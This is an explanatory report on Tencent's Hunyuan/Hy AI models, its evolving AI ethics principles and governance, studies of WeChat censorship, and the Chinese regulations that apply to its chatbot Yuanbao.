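# Tencent's AI models and its stance on AI ethics and governance

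## What AI does Tencent build, and how good is it?

Tencent is a technology company in Shenzhen, southern China. Ma Huateng (Pony Ma) founded it in 1998. Its best-known product is WeChat, a messaging and payments app called Weixin in China. It also publishes video games, sells advertising and rents out computing power through Tencent Cloud. It spent a record 85.75 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, according to LabIndex's *Tencent*, an undated directory entry on the company's AI work.

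Since 2023 Tencent has developed its own AI models under the name Hunyuan, recently shortened to Hy. Many are open-weight, meaning Tencent publishes the trained parameters for others to download, run and modify. Hunyuan models power Tencent's consumer chatbot app Yuanbao, its coding assistant CodeBuddy and its office assistant WorkBuddy. Tencent has published AI ethics principles since 2018, mostly through the Tencent Research Institute, its in-house think tank on technology, law and society.

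### The labs and the Hunyuan team

For years Tencent divided its AI research among several labs, the most prominent of which was Tencent AI Lab, opened in 2016. LabIndex also lists Youtu Lab, which works on computer vision; ARC Lab, which publishes a lot of open models and code; Robotics X; XR Vision Labs, which works on 3D and extended reality; and a Quantum Lab. Over the past year or so, Tencent has moved people and computing resources from these labs to the Hunyuan team, which builds its large models.

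Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, leads that team. He is a former OpenAI researcher who joined Tencent in the second half of 2025. Around the time he arrived, Tencent set up two new units, AI Infra and AI Data, and the AI Lab reportedly lost its deputy director, the speech-recognition researcher Yu Dong, according to Pandaily's *Tencent AI Lab Deputy Director Yu Dong Reportedly Departs*. Tencent disbanded the AI Lab in an internal notice of 20 March 2026. It kept only the lab's centre for collaboration with universities and moved some of the staff to Yao's team, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026).

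According to Yicai Global (2026), Tencent carried out a second merger on 23 July, combining Hunyuan's language-model department with its multimodal department, whose models handle images and video as well as text. Yao took charge of the resulting foundation-model department. Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) described multimodal AI as an area where Tencent had yet to stand out against rivals. Less than a month later, Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* reported that a source close to the company expected the role of Bo Liefeng, the former multimodal head, to change.

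Some of the older labs continued after the AI Lab ended. On 9 April 2026, Robotics X and Hunyuan's vision team released a small model for robots, which Tencent's *HY-Embodied* (2026) presents under the Hy name. According to GMT8 Press' *Tencent Cloud's AI business has been adjusted* (2026), Youtu Lab still had its own head, Wu Yunsheng, in March, although Tencent Cloud was moving three of his products to another executive. The status of ARC Lab, XR Vision Labs and the Quantum Lab since the reorganisation is less clear.

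The upheaval came amid some impatience with Tencent's pace. At a company conference on 5 June, Dowson Tong, who runs the cloud business, asked Yao on stage whether Tencent really had been slow in AI, as many people were saying. KrASIA's *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* reports the exchange and quotes a Hunyuan researcher who thought Yao was more eager to move fast than senior management. By then, Yao had hired several people from Seed, the AI research arm of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

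### From Hunyuan to Hy4

When Tencent introduced Hunyuan in 2023, it called the model more powerful than the versions of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama then available, according to *Former OpenAI research scientist launches new AI model for Tencent* (2026). In 2024 it released Hunyuan-Large, its first big open-weight language model. It has also released translation models, as well as HunyuanImage, HunyuanVideo and Hunyuan3D, which generate pictures, video clips and 3D objects. All of these are in the company's collections on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, along with Tencent's *Hy3 preview*.

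Tencent's last flagship before the current line was Hunyuan 2.0, released in December 2025. It had 406 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), according to Dataconomy's *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0 with 406B parameters* (2025). Yao's first major release, Hy3 preview, followed in April 2026. It was smaller, with 295 billion parameters, and could take in 256,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) at once, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief April 24* (2026). Tencent described it as the first model trained on rebuilt infrastructure. The finished Hy3 came out in July.

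Tencent's models have grown quickly. Hy4 preview, released on 29 August, has 770 billion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Hy4 Preview* that its files take up 1.56 terabytes, compared with 598 gigabytes for Hy3. Under what Tencent calls a preview-first approach, it ships an early version, collects complaints and then makes an official release.

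Tencent launched the official version of Hy4 on 4 November 2026. Unlike the preview, it can interpret images. It can also operate a computer through both graphical interfaces and the command line, and was specially trained on professional software such as Blender. At first customers could use it only through Tencent's products and paid interfaces. Tencent published the weights on 20 November, together with a safety card (a report on how the model's dangerous capabilities were tested), according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Hy4 flash, a smaller and cheaper model, became available on 16 November, and Tencent published its weights on 18 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026).

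### How Hy4 works

Hy4 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, whereas an ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token. Of Hy4's 770 billion parameters, 49 billion (about 6.4%) are active for any one token.

*Hy4 Preview*, Tencent's model card for the August version, describes a model with 78 layers, which process the text one after another. The first is an ordinary layer, and each of the other 77 contains 256 "routed" experts and one "shared" expert. For every token, a small component called a router selects the eight routed experts with the highest scores, and the shared expert always runs. This selection happens separately in each layer, so the model does not have one expert for law and another for chemistry.

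Eight out of 256 is 3.1%, about half the 6.4% above. The rest comes from parts that are always active. One can estimate their size from the dimensions in the model card. Each expert receives 6,144 numbers and works internally with 2,048. If it consists of three 6,144 × 2,048 weight matrices, as experts in such models usually do, it has about 37.7 million parameters. Multiplying by the number of experts and layers gives the following.

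| Part of the model | Total parameters | Active for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (256 in each of 77 layers) | 744 billion | 23 billion |
| Shared experts (1 in each of 77 layers) | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| Everything else: attention, the first layer, vocabulary tables | 23 billion | 23 billion |
| Whole model | 770 billion | 49 billion |

The last component's total is found by subtracting the others from 770 billion. The active column still adds up to Tencent's figure of 49 billion, which suggests that the assumption about the experts is right. More than half of the computing for each token happens in the parts that always run. According to Local Model Watch's *Tencent Hy4 マルチモーダルMoEモデルの公開* (2026), the final Hy4 has the same layers and dimensions, plus 1.23 billion parameters for vision.

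The design saves computing but not memory. Hy4 does about as much computing per token as a 49-billion-parameter model, but the machine running it has to hold all 770 billion parameters in memory, because any expert may be needed next. At two bytes each, the parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes. *Hy4 preview*, a setup guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, uses eight Nvidia B300 data-centre chips by default. Few individuals could therefore run the full model at home, even though the weights are free to download.

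Processing a million-token context takes a lot of computation. Standard attention, which a model uses to relate words to one another, compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation rises steeply with length. Hy4 uses a method from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, in which a lightweight index selects up to 2,048 relevant earlier tokens and the model applies full attention only to those. Several layers can reuse the same selection. Tencent credits DeepSeek and GLM, a model family from another Chinese developer, as inspirations, and it could draw on them because those rivals, like Tencent, publish their work.

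### What the licence permits

Tencent calls these models "open-source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because the weights alone do not provide the training data or a way to reproduce the training. Someone with the weights can still run the model, fine-tune it on new data or remove parts of it.

TechNode reported that Hy4's weights come under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. The licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the material without paying, even for commercial purposes, provided they keep the legal notices and mark the files they change. It has no limits by country or number of users and no list of forbidden uses. The permission cannot be revoked for anyone who follows the terms.

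Earlier Hunyuan licences were more restrictive. The model card for Hy3 preview listed its licence only as "other" rather than naming a standard one. Tencent switched to Apache 2.0 with the full Hy3 in July and dropped geographical restrictions that had held back adoption, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*, and developers of open models applauded the change. Hy4 preview kept the Apache licence.

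Tencent also published Hy4-base, which has had its initial training but not the further training that turns the model into an assistant. Local Model Watch lists this version under a separate "tencent-hy-license" and says it did not run some of its own measurements because of licensing. Apache 2.0 therefore may not cover every Hy4 release, and a company planning to build on one would be wise to read the licence in that release's repository.

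### How good is it?

Most of the published evidence comes from Tencent. The largest test it reported at the launch was in finance, where 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, judged performance on 579 tasks without knowing which model had produced which answer. Tencent reports average scores of 3.04 for Hy4, 2.97 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 2.68 each for Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. The three competitors are all Chinese open-weight models.

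The test's design is decent, with many raters, most of them outsiders. But the Hunyuan team ran it with Tencent Financial Technology, so Tencent chose the tasks and the rival models. It had also trained Hy4 on tens of thousands of financial tasks, so a finance test probably favored it. The published scores leave out the leading closed models from American companies. Hy4's lead over Kimi and GLM looks solid, but its lead over DeepSeek is only 0.07 points, and Tencent gave no margin of error.

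The preview's engineering test is less conclusive. In it, 163 experts, all from Tencent, compared answers to 203 tasks and rated them on a scale up to 4. Hy4 preview averaged 2.99, against 2.92 for GLM-5.3 and 2.94 for Kimi K3. Head to head, it beat GLM on 46.8% of tasks, lost on 40.4% and tied on the rest; against Kimi it won 51.2% and lost 40.9%. If each task yielded one verdict, the preview beat GLM by 95 wins to 82. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in three. For the Kimi result, the figure is about one in seven. Tencent claims only that the preview came out "slightly ahead", but 203 tasks are too few to establish even that. Tencent had also built training data around its own engineers' work, so the model may have suited these raters' habits unusually well.

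Tencent's figures on hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact, compare Hy4 only with its own preview. In internal evaluations, the hallucination rate fell from 12.95% to 7.2% within about two months, and errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1% to 5.6%. The lower hallucination rate is a real improvement if it holds up elsewhere, but it is little evidence of how Hy4 compares with other companies' models.

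On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Hy4-base scored 57.2, against 26.4 for the base version of Hy3 preview and 52.1 for DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro, according to Tencent figures reproduced by Local Model Watch. Hy4 has more than twice as many parameters as Hy3 preview, which evidently lets it store much more knowledge and seems to explain some of its progress. Its coding did not improve in the same way. Hy4-base scored 74.0 on MBPP-plus, a test of short Python programs, slightly below its predecessor's 77.4.

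The evaluation company Vals AI compiles the independent Vals Index from practical tasks. Hy4 scored 59.35% on 4 November, up from 53.21% for the preview, and ranked 13th of 33 models, according to Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026). It ranked fourth among open-weight models, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, the same three models it had beaten in Tencent's finance test. Both results can be right because a model can lead in finance and trail in general. The independent index deserves more weight for an overall ranking, and it places Hy4 among the better open-weight models but not at the top. Vals AI also recorded a large improvement in command-line tasks, from 8.08% for the preview to 39.39%.

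In late November Tencent's human resources department told staff that from 1 December non-technical employees could spend only 10% of their AI quota on outside models, and that from January everyone would use Hy4 by default (杨, 2026, *限制员工使用外部模型遭质疑，腾讯HR部门发全员信道歉*). Employees responded with examples of how the limits would hinder their work, and on 4 December the department apologised and scrapped the limits (*Tencent Just Apologized to Employees*, 2026).

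### Leaderboards, chips and self-improvement

In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 21 November, Yao's team said it no longer trains models to climb benchmark leaderboards, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. Some users had pointed out that Tencent did not publish results on common tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team answered that the best models now score too high on these tests for the results to distinguish between them, and that it prefers newer, harder tests such as Agents' Last Exam.

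The argument is reasonable, since the preview's Hugging Face page lists a GPQA Diamond score of 92.3, which leaves little room for improvement. However, shared benchmarks, despite their faults, let outsiders compare one company's results with another's, and Tencent runs most of the replacement tests itself. Tencent is also still interested in rankings. The headline of its launch announcement said Hy4 was joining the world's leading open-source models.

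The team acknowledged that Hy4 sometimes reasons for far too long before answering, and called this "overthinking" the hardest behaviour to fix in the later stages of training. They also want better creative writing and more readable prose. They expect the next generation to be much larger, while ByteDance and Kimi are heading towards a trillion parameters. It is unclear whether Tencent can get the chips for that. Asked if it could catch up with the most advanced models while restrictions limit the supply of AI chips, the team replied that it was making the most of what it has.

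That shortage gives some practical importance to Tencent's claim that its models have begun to help build themselves. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which is then more useful in the next round. Tencent reported that Hy4 preview helped optimise its own training methods, data, evaluations and low-level code by proposing changes, running experiments and using the results in further attempts. The company called this an "early-stage" loop.

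The only specific figure concerns the software that serves the model to users. Hy4 preview analysed bottlenecks there and, over several rounds, raised throughput, the amount of text the system handles in a given time, by 31.8%, so the same output needs about 24% less machine time. This makes the model cheaper to run and helps a company short of chips, but it does not make the model more intelligent. How impressive the gain is also depends on the baseline, which Tencent does not describe; a system that engineers had barely tuned would be easy to improve.

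Faster generation can indirectly make a model more capable. The team is investing heavily in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones, so a faster model can make more attempts on the same chips. The final Hy4 also brought Tencent a step closer to models that train themselves. Using a software framework called Hyra 2.0, it optimised the infrastructure for training smaller models of the same architecture. The announcement gives no figure for the gain. Tencent has not yet reported that a model improved in this way speeds up its successor's development by more than the previous model did, which it would need to do to show a self-improvement loop.

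## What does Tencent say AI should be?

Tencent's thinking on AI ethics began with a slogan, "Tech for Good" (科技向善). Tencent vice-president Jason Si, who heads the Tencent Research Institute, started a project under that name, according to CUHK Law's biographical note *Jason 个人信息* (2026). Tencent Research Institute's *Tech for Good* dates the project to 2017 and gives it two aims: to spread the benefits of new technology to most people, and to prevent misuse through the way products and services work. Tencent co-founder Tony Zhang called Tech for Good a "product ability". On that view, it is a skill that a product team should have, like good design, rather than a matter for the charity budget.

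Tencent's management soon took up the slogan "Tech for Good". In its social responsibility report for 2018, *2018 年腾讯企业社会责任报告* (2019), the company said it hoped the slogan would become part of its vision and mission. Tencent made this change in 2019, for its 21st anniversary, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference*. In an internal letter, it told employees to build social responsibility into its products, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Renews Company Mission and Vision*.

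For a product team, this should mean weighing social harm alongside user demand and sometimes leaving things out. Tencent's *Value for Users, Tech for Good* gives the example of its limits on children's gaming, which the company began to introduce in 2017. In mainland China, minors can now log in to its games only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and children under 12 cannot spend money in them, according to Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026). The limits cost Tencent revenue, but they are weak evidence of what the slogan achieves by itself because Chinese regulators imposed the current hours in 2021.

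### ARCC, the "ethical ark"

In late 2018 Pony Ma proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Si translated the four words into the acronym ARCC, pronounced "ark", and compared the principles to Noah's Ark. Most of the detail is in his elaboration, which the Tencent Research Institute publishes as an outline. *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, a World Economic Forum essay from May 2019, adds examples from Tencent's products.

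**Available.** AI should reach as many people as possible and treat them fairly. Si wants developers to look for bias while building a system and to use accurate, complete and representative data. He lists algorithm audits, impact assessments and ethics boards as possible checks, but doesn't say which a company must use. The essay's example is Miying, a Tencent system that screened medical images for cancer with radiologists in hundreds of hospitals. Miying illustrates wide access better than fairness, since the essay gives no accuracy figures for different groups of patients.

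AI should be **reliable**, which means it should withstand cyberattacks, pass rigorous tests and protect privacy by design. Tencent's self-driving cars, for instance, covered more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before they got a licence for public roads in Shenzhen. Si also asks for "digital security, physical security, and political security" but does not define the last. In Chinese official usage, it means above all the security of Communist Party rule. On that reading, a chatbot that produces politically forbidden text is unreliable.

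**Comprehensible.** Si thinks different people need different kinds of transparency. A regulator may need technical details, but a user mostly needs a plain explanation of a decision. For example, someone refused a loan would be told why but would not get the code, which may be a trade secret. Users should also know a system's purpose and limitations, and be able to challenge its decisions. Si wants relief for people harmed by AI, and respect for rights such as privacy and freedom of expression and information.

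**Controllable.** Humans should stay in charge, set boundaries on where AI may be used, and make sure its benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Si applies a "precautionary principle" to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks. A precautionary principle normally means acting against a grave danger before it is fully proven. Si says only that this AI should serve humanity's interests, without specifying what warning signs would justify stopping or who would decide. The World Economic Forum essay also takes a fairly relaxed view, warning against letting fears of extinction hold back new technology.

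Si calls ethics "just the beginning" and places it at the lowest of four levels of rules, which covers social conventions, moral rules and self-regulation. The second level is binding standards and regulations, the third is criminal law for malicious uses, and the fourth is international law, such as a possible United Nations convention on lethal autonomous weapons. ARCC is at the lowest level, so breaking it carries no penalty.

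As a delegate to China's national legislature in March 2019, Ma proposed official ethics codes for new technologies, ethics reviews, safety standards for AI applications and a common global framework for AI ethics, according to Huanqiu (2019), a Chinese news site. He also wanted the whole population to be taught digital literacy. In 2023, he wrote that AI might raise human well-being to a new stage but "could also inflict huge pain" through radical change, as quoted in Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of “huge pain” ahead as AI advances*.

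### What the institute wrote next

In July 2023, the institute, Tongji University and Tencent Cloud published a report on ten trends in large models. According to Wang (2023), in *Tencent report discusses impact of AI*, Si wrote in the preface that AI's progress in creative tasks was causing concern and that people should rethink its impact.

In January 2024, the institute released a report on the safety and ethics of large models. It wrote the report with a school of Tsinghua University, a Zhejiang University laboratory, Tencent's Hunyuan team and Tencent's security group Zhuque Lab, according to ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024). The Hunyuan team's involvement is notable because it trained the models, while ARCC had come from the chief executive and a policy institute.

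The report covered value alignment, which means making a model act in accordance with human values and intentions. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, put the topic in the headline of his newsletter, *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics*. *Tencent Report* (Anderson, 2024) describes the text as combining alignment with ordinary security, such as protecting a model's source code and development environment. The institute also drew on a list of ten critical vulnerabilities in language models from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an international security group, as Ding noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. He saw the list's use in Chinese reports as a sign that security knowledge was spreading across borders.

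Tencent now lists value alignment as a research area in its latest ESG (environmental, social and governance) report. It says it uses reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) to bring models into line with ethical standards. ARCC aimed for human control but did not include a method like this. However, Tencent refers only to "human values" in general and does not say whose values a model should follow when a user and the Chinese state disagree.

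Some of Tencent Research Institute's recent work is mainly about how industries use AI rather than about ethics. Its *Tech for Good* page lists a 2025 report on large models in finance, written with the accounting firm KPMG, and a report on AI in advertising.

The institute's newer formula for AI ethics is "reassure the public and empower humanity". Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance developed it in a companion volume to a report on superintelligence, released in July 2026. In the Center's *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), the two halves do not have equal weight. Reassurance sets the minimum standard, and empowerment gives the direction beyond it. This is an improvement on ARCC, which does not rank its four principles.

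For reassurance, the Fudan volume requires that people can interpret what an AI system does, intervene in it and trace its actions afterwards. The first two requirements resemble "comprehensible" and "controllable" in ARCC. Traceability would help victims seek redress, because they usually have to show which system caused the harm and who was running it. The volume also sets limits on using AI to enhance people, under the headings of capability, value and spirit. It is a scholarly interpretation of Tencent's formula and does not bind the company.

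### The five principles that replaced the four

Tencent now has five Responsible AI Principles, which it says it formalised in 2025. It commits to AI that always serves humanity; managing misuse and risks to privacy, data security and fairness; identifying and responding to dangers, with "safety red lines"; telling users what AI can and cannot do; and working with the rest of the industry. Tencent does not mention ARCC when it presents these principles.

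| Subject | ARCC | Responsible AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to humanity | Yes, with access for as many people as possible | Yes, but no aim of wide access |
| Fairness | Bias checks, with audits as an option | A risk to manage |
| Privacy and security | Yes, including "political security" | Yes, without "political security" |
| Explanation | Suited to the audience, including reasons for decisions | Capabilities and limitations, with explanations or labels |
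| Challenge and redress | Yes | No |
| Freedom of expression | Yes | No |
| Human control | Yes | Not stated |
| AI that matches or exceeds humans | Precautionary principle | No |
| Red lines | Boundaries on use, still to be defined | Yes, in research, deployment and operation |

The most serious losses are redress and the clause on superhuman AI. Tencent dropped that clause from its principles as its models became much more capable, which made the clause more necessary. Some of the missing material remains in the ESG report, where Tencent describes bias checks and a complaints channel. Tencent says it logs and analyses complaints to improve its models. That may well prevent later harm, but it doesn't provide the relief for victims that Si had asked for.

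The new list also focuses more on management. Si wrote mostly about what AI should be, whereas Tencent now writes largely about what it already does, saying it has "established" a mechanism and "continuously" refines a framework. An advantage is that the promises now cover a product's whole life, including after launch. But outsiders have few ways to tell whether Tencent is keeping them, especially when the important details are missing.

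### Who enforces the red lines?

Tencent does not list its red lines in the principles or the ESG report, so readers cannot tell whether these lines concern, for example, models that help with weapons, escape human control, or break content rules.

The main internal body is the AI Technical Committee, which sits under a company-wide Technical Committee. It assesses the security of AI projects, coordinates technical work across departments and oversees working groups on AI evaluation, trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms. Its members are the technical leads for AI in Tencent's business groups. They probably understand the systems well, but they also assess projects that their own groups want to launch.

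Before a launch, technical, security, operational and legal staff review the model for safety and compliance. After the launch, Tencent uses automated monitoring and checks samples manually. In 2025 it added standard procedures for developing, testing and deploying models. It does not say who can block a release, how often releases have been blocked, or whether the AI Technical Committee makes the final decision on a red line.

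Above these bodies, the board's Corporate Governance Committee oversees ESG matters and meets the company's ESG Working Group twice a year. The working group has special committees for privacy, biodiversity, diversity, supply chains and communication, but none for AI. Tencent Cloud is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. An auditor can use the standard to check that a company has a process and follows it, but the certificate does not show that a particular model is safe.

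Tencent is much more open about another set of red lines, its rules against corruption. A dedicated department investigates violations and reports to the board's Audit Committee every quarter. In 2025 the department investigated more than 70 cases, and Tencent dismissed more than 90 people. Publishing comparable figures for AI, such as the number of launches delayed or refused, would make the safety red lines more credible.

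### WeChat as a test

Si put freedom of expression and "political security" in the same framework without saying which should prevail when they conflict. WeChat shows how Tencent handles that conflict in practice. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has studied the app's censorship for years.

For Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016), researchers sent 26,821 keywords, collected from other Chinese apps, between accounts registered to Chinese, American and Canadian phone numbers. WeChat filtered messages only for accounts registered in mainland China, and kept filtering them if the owner later switched to a foreign number. It was stricter in group chats, which reach more people. It blocked one harmless message that mentioned a birthday on June 4, being a student and a book about democracy movements because all three terms appeared together, although each got through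 separately. WeChat notified neither sender nor recipient, though it had previously told senders that local law prevented delivery. According to the Hartford Business Journal, Tencent replied that it "respects and complies to local laws and regulations".

That study came before ARCC, but the filtering continued after it. In early 2020, the researchers used a Canadian account to send words from COVID-19 news stories to a second Canadian account and a Chinese one, and checked which messages only the second Canadian account received, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat reportedly censors messages about coronavirus even when they’re true*. Citizen Lab's *WeChat Censorship* reports that they found more than 500 blocked keyword combinations.

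Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) indirectly detected surveillance of WeChat users outside China by using a delay in the app's censorship. WeChat keeps a list of "hashes", short codes computed from files it has judged sensitive. If someone sends a file whose hash is on the list to a Chinese account, WeChat can block it immediately. A new document takes longer to analyse, so the first copy used to get through.

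They created three new documents about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and first sent them in a chat among Canadian accounts only. When they then sent the same files to a chat with a Chinese account, WeChat blocked all three immediately. It had not immediately blocked any of more than 100 documents sent to a Chinese account without that first step. WeChat immediately blocked 60 out of 60 images with the first step and 49 out of 60 without it, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

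In a further experiment that needed no statistics, the researchers made 20 pairs of images, each with one sensitive and one harmless image that shared the same hash. After they sent the sensitive images between foreign accounts, WeChat blocked all 20 harmless images sent to a Chinese account. It blocked none when the sensitive images had not been sent first. Because the harmless images contained nothing objectionable, WeChat must have added their hashes to its blocklist after analysing the foreign users' chat.

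This is strong evidence that foreign users' files helped build China's censorship system in late 2019 and early 2020. The researchers found no censorship of messages between foreign accounts and could not tell how long the surveillance had been going on. Tencent's data protection office did not answer their questions. After publication, the company stated that all content shared among international users "is private", according to the Inquirer's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship* (2020). That does not explain the blocked images. Software can analyse a file and keep its hash without showing the file to anyone else. Tencent had earlier denied that WeChat stored or analysed chats at all, a claim disputed in Quartz's *Tencent’s WeChat denies storing chat history but its users are monitored*.

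Chinese law requires platforms to control content, so Tencent must censor WeChat in China to stay in business there. It could still tell users when it blocks a message, as it once did, and explain to foreign users what happens to their files. Tencent fell short of ARCC's standard of informing people about a system's function and impact. WARC, a marketing publication, reported that Seng Yee Lau, a Tencent senior vice-president, once said the company must uphold its integrity "above the requirements of the law". But Tencent has mostly cited legal compliance in its replies about WeChat.

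Legal duties in China also poorly explain a more recent dispute. FreeWeChat, a website run by the anti-censorship group GreatFire, has preserved more than 700,000 posts that WeChat censored. In June 2025 a security firm acting for Tencent asked the site's American host, Vultr, to suspend it for infringing trademarks. The firm also objected that the site displayed articles blocked on WeChat, according to Index on Censorship's *China media giant Tencent gags anti-censorship website FreeWeChat* (2025). In November Vultr gave notice that it would end its service, and GreatFire moved the site to another host.

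Tencent objected to the articles themselves, so this seems to be more than a dispute over a name, although a company is entitled to defend its trademarks and Index on Censorship campaigned on GreatFire's side. Tencent also says it endorses the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek and share information across borders. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

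### What investors obtained

Shareholders have raised some of the same problems privately. EOS, the arm of the investment manager Federated Hermes that engages with companies for investors, began discussing AI ethics with Tencent in January 2019. Later that year it recommended that Tencent adopt principles for the ethical use of AI, according to Federated Hermes' *Tencent case study* (2023). Ma had proposed ARCC only months before, so EOS either had not noticed it or did not regard it as company policy.

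In 2023 Tencent introduced an AI Data Security Management Policy, which is guided by the four ARCC principles and mandatory for all its businesses. It covers matters such as collecting no more data than necessary. Tencent had also published a report on explainable AI in 2021, which EOS called the first of its kind in China.

EOS made less progress on surveillance and government access to data. In 2020 it cited the reports about foreign WeChat users and asked Tencent for regular figures on government requests that affect privacy. Tencent published a policy on how it handles such requests, but by the end of 2023 it had not published the figures. Tencent also declined to list all its uses of AI, a task it considered burdensome. In May 2023 EOS took up an allegation by the ratings firm Sustainalytics that Tencent had breached a United Nations human rights principle through content moderation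 and sharing user data with the Chinese government. Sustainalytics later improved Tencent's overall risk rating from medium to low, citing better data protection.

It is unclear how much of this the investors caused. Tencent checked the case study before publication, and one of the listed outcomes, a central website for privacy policies, dates from 2018, before the talks began. Regulation has since produced some of the openness that investors wanted. The *WeChat DSA Transparency Report 2026* (2026), which Tencent published to comply with the European Union's Digital Services Act, covers content moderation during 2025, but only for the service offered to users in the EU.

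## What do Chinese law and industry pledges require of Tencent?

China has no general AI law. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that the country was speeding up research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). For now, Tencent has to follow several narrower regulations, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public-facing AI services. These regulations place many requirements on a chatbot such as Yuanbao but few on the model weights that Tencent publishes for download, which fall mostly under official guidance and voluntary pledges.

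### Yuanbao's path through the rules

Tencent launched its Yuanbao chatbot in May 2024 (Caixin Global, *Tencent Joins the Chatbot Race with Launch of ‘Yuanbao’*, 2024). Four sets of rules apply to a chatbot like this, and they overlap considerably.

The oldest of these rules, in force since 2022, covers recommendation algorithms. A company must file its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launching a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", the official wording for services that could sway or organise large numbers of people. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology for companies in the capital of Tencent's home province, lists the required documents: a signed commitment, an account of how the company manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a summary for publication.

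The deep synthesis rules followed in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. The rules require Tencent to verify users' real identities and label content that could mislead the public. If a tool edits someone's face or voice, Tencent must prompt the user to get that person's consent. The filing duty also covers companies that supply the technology, so it can apply to Tencent when another company's app runs on Hunyuan.

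The third set is the CAC's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment as well as the algorithm filing. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) call these two steps the core of the regime in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. A company applies to its provincial cyberspace office, which forwards the application to the CAC. If the service passes, the CAC publishes its filing number. Although the procedure is called 备案, which means putting something on record, it works more like a licence because an applicant can fail it.

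The national cybersecurity standards committee's 2024 requirements describe the assessment. The company must assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a separate set it ought to answer, which prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. The 31 risks include forbidden political content, discrimination, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers. None of them covers whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a chatbot's filing mainly shows that it passed a content test.

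An app that calls another company's filed model only has to register with the local office. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 apps had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). About 60% of those filings came in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records that the CAC announced another 72 services and 49 apps in May 2026. At that pace, filing is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for a company with Tencent's legal department.

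Once a service is running, the company must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product page, according to a notice on Beijing's filings carried by 智通財經 (2025). Users can check the number against the public list. The company is also responsible for what the service generates. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

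Since 1 September 2025, Yuanbao has also had to follow rules on labelling AI-generated content. A visible or audible label tells people that AI made a text, picture or recording, and a hidden label in the file's metadata identifies the service that produced it. As the owner of WeChat, where many such files end up, Tencent must also check uploads for the hidden label and add a notice for readers when it finds one. If there is no label but Tencent detects signs of AI, it must mark the file as suspected AI content.

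Metadata is the weak point of this system. The hidden information easily disappears when someone compresses or edits a file, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by CAICT (中国信息通信研究院), a think tank under the industry ministry. The report also found a lot of unlabelled AI content on short-video platforms.

### Penalties and enforcement

The fines in these rules are small. A company that fails to file an algorithm gets a warning. If it refuses to correct the failure, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The generative AI measures have no fines of their own and refer to broader laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service. The deep synthesis and labelling rules also rely on other laws for penalties.

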